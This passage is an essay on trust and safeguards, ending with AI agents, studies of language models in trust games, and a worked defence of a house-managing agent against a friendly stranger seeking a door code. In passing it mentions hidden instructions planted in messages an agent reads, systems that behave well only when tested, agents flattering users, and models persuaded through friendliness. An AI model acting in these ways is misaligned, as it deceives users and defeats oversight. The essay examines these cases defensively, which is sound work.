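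In August she considers giving him her key. If he is well-meaning, this is worth 10 to her. If he is hostile, she assumes he will now take advantage of her, and she will lose 60 or 600, depending on what she leaves in the house.

| How often a hostile neighbour does small favours | Chance he is hostile after five | Expected value if she could lose 60 | Expected value if she could lose 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
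| Half the time | 0.008 | +9.5 | +5.3 |
| 90% of the time | 0.13 | +1.0 | −68.5 |
| Always | 0.20 | −4.0 | −112.0 |

The record is the same in every row. Whether it justifies giving him the key depends on how patient a hostile neighbour would be, and she can't learn that from five favours. The favours do show that he is competent and that he behaves well when there is little to gain from behaving badly. They also make it unlikely that he is hostile and unable to resist a petty opportunity. But a patient hostile neighbour would also have a perfect record, like the miller who delivers on time so that the baker will come to depend on him.

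Her assumption that well-meaning people never fail is also too strict. The first time the neighbour forgot a parcel, she would be certain he was hostile. If she allows for honest mistakes, one lapse counts less against him, but she also has to be more careful about what she excuses.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most natural safeguard is to start small. This limits what she can lose while she is learning, but it delays the benefits and, as the table shows, may teach her little about what will happen when more is at stake. She can learn more by raising the stakes gradually. A thief who is trusted with a parcel now and expects to be trusted with the whole house next month has good reason to wait. If next month's opportunity will be only slightly better, he gains less by waiting and is more likely to steal early. But each test has to include some real temptation, so she can't learn much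 without risking something.

A second safeguard is to make one's cooperation depend on the other person's. The best-known rule for this is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did last. Suppose two players each earn 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Over ten rounds against somebody who always defects, a tit-for-tat player earns 9, only 1 less than if she had defected throughout. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each.

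Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident stops them, and their average score falls from 3 a round to 2.5. More forgiving rules avoid this but can be exploited. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row will ignore an isolated accident, but an exploiter who defects every other round will average 4 and leave her with 1.5. Forgiving at random is safer. If she overlooks a random quarter of defections, a quarrel with someone who follows the same rule lasts about four rounds on average. Someone who always defects against her averages 2, and someone who defects every other round averages just under 3, so both would do better by cooperating.

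Someone can cooperate conditionally without believing that the other party has goodwill, or even that it lacks ill will. The captain could do this with the major by answering each truce the major keeps with another. Carter and Weber describe research by Kelley and Stahelski which found that cooperative people tend to match the other person's behaviour, and correctly see the world as a mixture of cooperators and competitors. Competitive people compete with everyone, which makes others compete with them, so they conclude that everyone is competitive. Conditional cooperation works only when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and she can notice and survive a defection. It does not help against a neighbour who reads her letters without leaving a trace, or one who burns the house down once.

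She can cap in advance any loss she couldn't survive, as with the damage limit in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model. Putting her jewellery in the bank reduces her possible loss from 600 to 60, which is enough to make giving him the key worthwhile in the middle row of the table. Capping the loss also means giving up whatever the exposure would have gained her. If the baker splits her order between two millers, neither can ruin her, but she may lose a bulk discount.

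The remaining option is to have someone else punish betrayal, such as a court, an employer or an agency that holds deposits. This protects people who will never meet again, which tit for tat cannot do. It costs money, works only for breaches that an outsider can verify, and may offend or discourage a conscientious trustee. It also makes the trustee's record less informative. If the penalty is severe enough that a hostile neighbour would always behave, the traveller learns nothing from his good behaviour, and the chance that he is hostile will still be 0.2 when the penalty stops applying.

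### How a well-meaning party can identify itself

If two parties both follow tit for tat and have begun to retaliate in every round, they will never stop, because each is waiting for the other to stop first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to end such a cycle, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, makes a small concession without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to respond. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger. The first side keeps enough weapons to defend itself in case it has misjudged the other. President Kennedy took a step of this kind in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A treaty banning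 such tests followed that summer.

Small concessions are safe, but a hostile state can safely make them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) used game theory to work out when a concession can show that a state is trustworthy. He found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

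A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Each of two states thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other is well-meaning. A well-meaning state would gain 30 from lasting peace with another well-meaning state. A hostile state would gain 20 from exploiting a well-meaning state that trusted it. Neither type gains anything if the other state is hostile. A concession that wins the other's trust is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to a well-meaning state and 0.6 × 20 = 12 to a hostile one.

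| Cost of the concession | Would a well-meaning state make it? | Would a hostile state make it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Yes | No |
| 25 | No | No |

Only a concession of 15 shows which kind of state made it. If a hostile state stood to gain 35 from treachery, a concession would be worth 21 to it, so it would match anything a well-meaning state would give up. The traveller had the same problem with the burglar, who had more to gain from her trust than an honest house-sitter did. As with the deposit, the solution is to find something that is a greater sacrifice for a hostile party than for an honest one. Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men, which would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government that was planning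 an invasion.

Deep distrust makes reassurance harder. If each state puts the chance that the other is well-meaning at only 0.2, a concession has to involve a loss of between 4 and 6 to show which kind of state made it, and neither state knows the other's figures precisely enough to aim for such a narrow range. Offensive realists, a group of international relations theorists, argue that states must always assume the worst about each other. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory to see whether this view is too gloomy, and they report strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. That is good evidence that people interpret concessions involving sacrifice roughly as the model predicts, although students playing for small sums have less to fear than governments do.

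A state can pass Kydd's test for selfish reasons. It only has to gain more from peace than a hostile state would gain from treachery, and it doesn't have to care about the other side's citizens. A concession that passes the test can therefore be good evidence that a state isn't hostile without being evidence that it is benevolent.

### Whether safeguards replace trust

If the traveller puts her jewellery in the bank, takes a deposit and asks for photographs, she may seem to be managing her neighbour rather than trusting him. Beckert raises this objection to much of the literature. He holds that it counts as trust only when someone can neither rule out exploitation nor calculate its probability, so theories that explain trust by power, norms or institutions explain it away. On his view, people who are compelled to cooperate do not trust each other.

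But Beckert also thinks that no institution covers every eventuality and that some doubt always remains, so there is still room for trust alongside the safeguards. And since people trust others with particular things, the traveller can keep her jewellery in the bank and still trust the neighbour with her plants. Similarly, the baker who can't trust the miller in Christmas week could buy her Christmas flour elsewhere and rely on him for the rest of the year.

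A safeguard may even make trust easier. A traveller who leaves diamonds in her desk might lie awake on holiday wondering whether the neighbour looking after her house is reliable. Once the diamonds are in the bank, she stops questioning his reliability and so, in Nguyen's sense, trusts him with the house.

The reply is weaker when the safeguard covers what she is supposed to trust him with. With a daily photograph of the plants, she has little need to trust him about the watering, though her letters are as exposed as before. The reply also depends on why she wants the safeguard. If she locks the study because she thinks diamonds might tempt anyone, she has no reason to worry about her ferns, because they aren't tempting. But if she thinks he wants to hurt her, he could also do that by letting the ferns die.

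## Artificial agents as the trusted party and as the one who trusts

Suppose the traveller leaves an AI agent, a program that can act for her without her approving each step, in charge of her house for a fortnight. It runs the watering system and the door lock, answers her messages and can spend up to £200 on whatever the house needs. The timer in the hall only switches on a light, but the agent has the kind of discretion that worried Baier, because it has to decide what to do if a pipe leaks or a stranger asks for the door code. If trust requires goodwill and the agent has none, she can rely on it but not trust it, however well it does the job.

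### Ryan's argument

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. It responds to the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which wanted the technology itself, not only its makers, to be trustworthy.

Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it, but he denies that it can have the right kind of motive. On accounts like Jones's, the trustee has to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and Ryan thinks that a system without feelings can't be moved by anything. Other accounts require the trustee to answer for what it ought to do, and he thinks an AI system can't bear responsibility. An AI system can meet the conditions of the remaining accounts, where motive doesn't matter, but Ryan says that these accounts describe only reliance.

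Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. He feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its software left it no choice. This is weak evidence about machines, since a human taxi driver who refused to run the light wouldn't have betrayed Tavani either. A better test would be a navigation system that adds ten minutes to the journey to pass a shop whose owner has paid for the detour. Tavani might well feel betrayed then, but probably by the company that took the money, as Ryan would expect.

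Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. An agent that answers letters, books plumbers and controls a lock doesn't fit the description of narrow AI well. But his objection was that AI systems have no feelings and can't bear responsibility, and doing more kinds of task doesn't by itself change that.

If an AI system can't have goodwill because it has no feelings, it presumably can't have ill will either. The traveller can then be sure that her agent isn't hostile, but it could still hurt her because its maker profits from the harm, because she described the task badly, or because a thief has hidden instructions in a message it reads. To judge whether she is safe, she needs to know whose purposes it serves.

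### Trusting the makers

Ryan thinks people can trust the makers of AI systems. For example, an eBay customer relies on the website to work, but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. Ryan also has a moral reason for distinguishing reliance on a system from trust in its maker. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, he doesn't want the manufacturer to escape responsibility by blaming the car.

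In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which concerns a friend's intentions, from social trust, which concerns how predictably strangers behave. He argues for regulating the organisations that control and use AI, rather than AI itself.

But the traveller may find it hard to know which organisation to trust. One company might have trained the model behind her agent, while another built the app and a third made the lock. The philosopher Fei Song proposed in 2023 that we can trust such a network as a whole if the people in it are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that a network can treat people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. For instance, a bank with kind staff and an accurate model of past lending might keep refusing loans to people from one part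 of town. The objection seems right, and it also applies to institutions without AI.

### Trustworthiness without goodwill

Kelp and Simion think a machine can be trustworthy. On their account, being trustworthy to do something means being disposed to meet one's obligation to do it. AI systems have functions, and a function sets a standard for how a thing should work. A heart, for example, should pump blood. The standard applies only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody has installed hasn't failed to meet any obligation.

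They also question the claim that machines can't betray us. Like Hawley, they connect betrayal with expectations about what the other party *ought* to do, and they think a machine's function justifies such expectations. They add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. This point is weak, because people also say they don't trust the weather.

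The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a more serious objection. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and it might do this very well by promoting conspiracy theories. On Kelp and Simion's account, it would then seem perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy *to keep people watching*, which needn't make it trustworthy in other ways. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the viewer, because the system's job isn't to benefit her. Her position is like that of the baker with the scheming miller.

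Kelp and Simion also argue that we have a practical need to explain how trusting AI can be rational. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, but people may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) argues instead that communicating a system's reliability is enough, and that it is unethical to promote moral trust in something that cannot be trustworthy.

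Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a diagnostic system misses 5 tumours in 100 and that he misses 10. If this persuades her to use the system, evidence of its reliability was enough. If it doesn't, she may be worried about something the figures don't cover, such as whether the hospital bought the system to save money. That worry is about the hospital's motives, so a better account of what makes machines trustworthy wouldn't remove it.

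Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the view that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of correct diagnoses. This record is better evidence than five small favours from a neighbour, who might be waiting for a chance to steal something, as a diagnostic system presumably isn't. A good record would be much weaker evidence about a system that could detect tests and behaved well only during them.

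Other philosophers want a separate notion of trust for machines. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that motive-based accounts of trust are difficult to apply to AI and offers a pragmatic alternative. *Keep Trusting* proposes that trust in AI and trust in people share a core but are distinct. It argues that a purely epistemic account, one concerned only with what we can know or predict, can't explain how trustworthy AI differs from merely reliable AI. It relates the difference to the values involved in how people design and use a system.

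### Functional concern for the user

An agent could meet some of these demands if it had functional concern for the user, meaning that it gives weight to her interests when it acts, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose the traveller asks her agent to find the cheapest flight home, and that flight lands an hour after the last train has left. An agent with functional concern would point this out, even though she never mentioned trains.

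Caring about her interests in this sense is different from seeking her approval. An agent that seeks her approval might tell her that her dying ferns look lovely, because users rate cheerful messages highly. She would be pleased until she came home and saw the ferns. Pelligra similarly distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Testers can look for this difference by observing how an agent behaves when the truth is unwelcome, or when it has no reason to expect that anyone will check.

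Ryan would object that nothing matters to the agent, so it doesn't do any of this for the traveller's sake. If he is right, functional concern falls short of goodwill. That would matter a great deal if she wanted a friend, but it matters less for the care of her house, where she needs the agent to keep giving weight to her interests in situations that neither she nor its makers foresaw. Baier thought we need goodwill because threats and habits don't cover such situations. Functional concern could take the place of goodwill, but only if it persists in those situations, and good behaviour in familiar ones is limited evidence that it will.

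### Whether people trust machines that seem kind

People might trust a machine because they think it is kind, even if it can't be, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that trust in AI mainly concerns ability and reliability, because users aren't trying to work out its intentions. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) cites work suggesting that users do attribute motives and intentions to chatbots. But it also cites a 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues for the claim that trust in chatbots often comes from thinking them competent and able to reason. These findings are compatible, since someone can wonder what a chatbot wants but follow its advice because it seems clever.

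Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance. Some questions were factual, such as when the light bulb was invented, while others were emotional or moral, such as what to do if you want revenge. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. They mostly preferred AI for facts and people for social and moral questions. Students who already trusted people less were more likely to choose AI.

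The researchers call this "deferred trust", and suggest that people who distrust others turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent. If neutrality is the attraction, these students don't need to think that the chatbot wishes them well. They may prefer it because they think it holds no grudges and won't gossip, which is something like the non-hostility belief. But the questionnaire measured how much they trusted each guide, not what they thought its intentions were. The sample was also small, and choosing a chatbot to look up a date needn't involve trust in any demanding sense.

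A warm manner could lead people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite a 2025 study by Aly and colleagues to support the claim that people may feel affective trust towards chatbots that seem human, and question them less. That is plausible, because people are used to treating compassion and guilt as signs of good character, and a program can easily produce the words for both. Those words are no better as evidence than the would-be house-sitter's friendly manner. But questioning a chatbot less is a mistake only if its answers have not become more accurate, so a study has to measure both questioning and accuracy. One experiment varied friendliness while holding the quality of the argument fixed, but its listeners were machines.

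### What language models expect from strangers

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Xie and colleagues (2024) had models play trust games as invented people and reported that the models generally showed trust. Researchers have since tried to explain this behavior.

Yan and colleagues wanted to know how much money 20 models expect the receiver in a trust game to return. They showed each model the results of five earlier games and asked what fraction a new receiver would return. They used the answer to generate five new results, then showed the model those and asked again. They repeated this 30 times. Each answer should combine the results shown with the model's prior expectation, so over repeated rounds the starting results should lose their influence and leave only the expectation.

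For example, suppose a model expects receivers to return 37%, and holds this view as firmly as if it had already seen receivers make decisions about 17 units of money. The receivers in each set of five games get 75 units in total. If they return 90% of it at the start, the model's next answer should be

(0.37 × 17 + 0.90 × 75) / (17 + 75) ≈ 0.80

The next two answers are about 0.72 and 0.66. After 20 steps, the answer is within about 0.01 of 0.37, apart from chance variation. Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each model, starting from returns between 10% and 90%, and found that they usually settled within 20 steps.

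The method estimates a model's average expectation better than its uncertainty. If the model in this example always gave its best single estimate, the spread of its answers would be about a third too narrow. This makes it harder to compare a model's whole range of expectations with that of humans.

Human receivers return 37% on average, and GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human pattern. Expectations were lower for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and for some other models they had two peaks, as if receivers would be either generous or stingy. GPT-4.1's expectations also predicted what it returned when it played the receiver, with a correlation of 0.82. But the human figures predicted GPT-4.1's returns almost equally well, so the result is only slight evidence that the method measured something specific to GPT-4.1.

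Yan and colleagues then described the sender to GPT-4.1 as high or low in warmth and in competence. The table shows the average share of the money that GPT-4.1 expected the receiver to return, calculated from their results.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Low warmth | 18% | 20% |
| High warmth | 35% | 45% |

The sender's warmth made much more difference than their competence, which mattered mainly when the sender was also warm. The sender is the truster in this game, so GPT-4.1 was predicting how well a receiver would repay a kind sender, not deciding whether to risk money on a kind receiver. The result is therefore closer to trust responsiveness than to trust in benevolent people.

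### Building trust between models

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tried to make models trust each other. They paired each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with a copy of itself. In some conversations the copies exchanged friendly messages, and in others the researchers supplied a friendly conversation they had written. They also tried telling the truster in its instructions that it had a trusting relationship with the other agent, such as a long collaboration.

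They then measured trust in three ways:

- They gave the truster an 18-question survey that psychologists use with couples, which asks how dependable and predictable the partner is and how much faith one has in them.
- They had it play investment games with budgets of up to $100,000.
- They had the other agent argue against an answer the truster would normally give, and recorded whether the truster changed its answer.

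Friendly conversation greatly increased GPT-4o's reported faith in the other agent but barely changed DeepSeek-V3's survey answers. In the investment games, trust-building mostly helped with Gemini. When the stakes were high, it made DeepSeek-V3 invest less. Even without any trust-building, one of the models invested 58% of its budget on average when the budget was small but only 33% when it was large.

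The results on persuasion are the most worrying. The counterargument was the same each time, so a friendly conversation beforehand gave the truster no better reason to change its mind. The truster still changed its answer more often after every kind of trust-building. Some questions had a factual answer, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, while others asked which of two politicians had done more good.

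Changing one's answer isn't always a sign of trust. People sometimes give in to end an argument, and models often agree with whoever they are talking to. But a truster that gives in is vulnerable whatever the reason, and a hostile agent can make friendly conversation as easily as an honest one can.

Methods that did well on one survey scale tended to do well on the others, but the correlations between the survey, the games and the persuasion tests ranged from low to strongly negative. Asking a model how much it trusts another agent therefore seems a poor way to find out what it will risk or how easily the other agent can sway it. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the survey answers partly reflect the models' tendency to please.

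### What models predict and what they do

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked models how a trait such as age or openness affects trust, then had each model play the sender in a trust game as 50 invented people, and compared its predictions with its moves. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model's predictions and moves put the groups in the same order, and −1 means that the order was reversed. The table gives the median correlation across nine traits.

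| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust in general, after reading the game's rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent in the game | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The correlations differed widely between traits, which the medians don't show. All the models correctly predicted the order of the amounts sent at different levels of their characters' openness, but for education every correlation was negative. Some traits also had very few levels. Citizenship had only two, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1.

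Reminding the models of their own predictions before they played made the two Llama models more consistent, but reduced Gemma's correlation from 0.40 to about zero. When the researchers asked models to forecast their own moves over six rounds, most forecasts were less accurate for later rounds. The models were acting as other people throughout, so the study doesn't measure how far they themselves trust anyone. But the results are a reason to test how an agent behaves as well as ask how it would behave.

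A model's beliefs about who the other player is can matter too. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. If both put in everything, each ends the round with 16 points. But a player gets back only 0.8 of each point they contribute, so they end up with more points by keeping it, whatever the other player does.

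Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When told it was playing itself, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if both players had instructions to favour the common good, and 3.0 points more if both had instructions to be selfish. For three of the four models, contributions already differed by 2 or 3 points between the two conditions in the first round, before the models had any evidence of how the other player would behave.

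Most of these effects shrank, and some reversed, after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.9 points more when told it was playing itself under the original instructions, but 0.3 points less under the new ones. The experiment shows that an unverified claim about identity can change how much an agent gives away, but not that models have goodwill towards their own kind.

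### Trust or imitation

A model's moves in a trust game may imitate human text. Researchers have published thousands of results from the game, so a model that predicts a return of 37% may have learned that figure from the literature. To test this, researchers could disguise the game as an unfamiliar story, change the payoffs so that the usual answers are bad ones, and see whether the risks the model takes still depend on the evidence about its partner.

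Models in these experiments also have nothing to lose, because the $100,000 is imaginary, so they can't accept the vulnerability that trust involves. The traveller's agent, by contrast, has a real door code and £200 of real money to look after. The loss would be the traveller's, but people also trust others with things that belong to someone else, as when a nanny lets a friend hold the baby.

The gap between what models say and what they do is weaker evidence that they only imitate trust than it seems. Glaeser and colleagues found a similar gap in people, and we don't conclude from it that people only imitate trust. One can also learn something by imitation and then really do it, as children do with language.

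Whether an artificial agent can trust depends on the account of trust. A program could trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense if its estimates of the other agent's ability and willingness controlled its decisions. For Jones, trust involves an emotional attitude, and a model's friendly messages are poor evidence that it has one. Experiments so far don't establish that models trust in either sense, because they haven't shown that a stable estimate of the other agent controls what the model risks. They have also mostly used models that newer ones have replaced.

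### Good faith and guardedness between agents

Developers have to decide how their agents should treat strangers, whether or not this amounts to trust. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on, such as its users, from everyone else Claude meets. Under it, Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. It should treat those instructions as information, and may be suspicious of an agent that is clearly adversarial or has ill intent.

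Under this guidance, Claude addresses other agents in good faith but acts guardedly. It doesn't have to believe that they are benevolent, or even harmless. Its good faith is more like a presumption in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. The presumption carries little risk as long as it only makes Claude courteous, but it would be dangerous if it also led Claude to share the door code, since a patient hostile agent will hide its intentions until it has what it wants.

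Agents can also be too cooperative with each other. If several hundred agents work together to break into an outside company's computers, their cooperation is no evidence of goodwill towards anyone else.

### A friendly request from an unknown agent

While the traveller is away, her agent receives a message from an agent it has never dealt with. The other agent says it works for a heating firm and hopes she is enjoying the sunshine. It asks for her boiler's model number, and for a door code so that an engineer can service the boiler on Thursday.

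Her agent should separately estimate whether the firm would do the job well, whether the sender of the message means harm, and how much damage the sender could do. Suppose it puts the chance that the sender is hostile at 0.1 and the chance that an honest firm would do the job well at 0.8. It could grant either request or offer a visit while the traveller's sister is in the house. The values below are invented.

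| | Gain if the job goes well | Loss if an honest firm does it badly | Loss if the sender is hostile | Expected value | Highest acceptable chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model number | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1.3 | 62% |
| Offer a visit while the sister is in | 8 | 5 | 20 | +2.9 | 21% |
| Give the door code | 10 | 5 | 600 | −53.7 | 1.2% |

For the door code, the calculation is

0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) − 0.1 × 600 = −53.7

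The agent can therefore give the model number and offer a visit, but it should not share the door code. When it offers the visit, it should say only that someone will be in at ten on Thursday, because explaining that the owner is abroad until the 14th would tell a possible burglar when the house will be empty.

Separate estimates also stop evidence for one thing from counting as evidence for another.

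| Estimate | What should change it | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Qualifications and earlier work for the traveller | A confident or friendly tone |
| Intention | Confirmation from the firm through a channel the sender doesn't control | Compliments, or a claim to run on the same model |
| Possible damage | What the code opens, for how long, and who is in the house | Promises by the sender |

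For example, if the agent found excellent reviews of the firm and became certain that it would do the job well, the expected value of giving out the code would rise only to −51, because a burglar can use the name of an excellent firm.

Evidence about intention is worth more here. The agent could find the firm's phone number on last year's invoice and ask whether it sent the message. Suppose the firm would confirm a real request 95% of the time, but a false one only 1% of the time, perhaps because a thief has access to its systems. If the firm confirms the request, the chance that the sender is hostile falls from 10% to about 0.1%, and the expected value of giving out the code becomes about +6.3.

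References from other strangers are less useful. Suppose three unknown agents vouch for the sender, and the traveller's agent thinks each is three times as likely to vouch for an honest sender as for a hostile one. If it treats the references as independent, the chance of hostility falls from 10% to about 0.4%, and it hands over the code. But if one burglar controls all three agents, their references provide no evidence and the chance is still 10%. A burglar can easily invent identities, so the traveller's agent should count only references that it can trace to separate people.

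Even after the firm confirms the request, the traveller may want a limit on possible damage, as in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model. If she sets it at 50, her agent must ask her before giving anyone a code that could cost her 600. The agent could also reduce the possible damage by creating a code that works for only one hour, while her sister is there. Limiting the damage protects her whatever the sender intends, so it is often the best first step.

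The agent can do all this politely. It can thank the sender, say that it confirms every such request with the firm, and offer Thursday at ten. An honest firm loses a few minutes and has little reason to feel insulted, since the rule applies to everyone.

The main weakness of this design is that a language model may have to supply the estimates. If friendly conversation makes models easier to persuade, it could also lower the agent's estimate of hostility without any new evidence. As a precaution, a separate program could make the decision using only the sender's request and the facts the agent has verified. The traveller should also test the agent before she leaves by sending it friendly requests from invented firms and counting how often it gives away the code.
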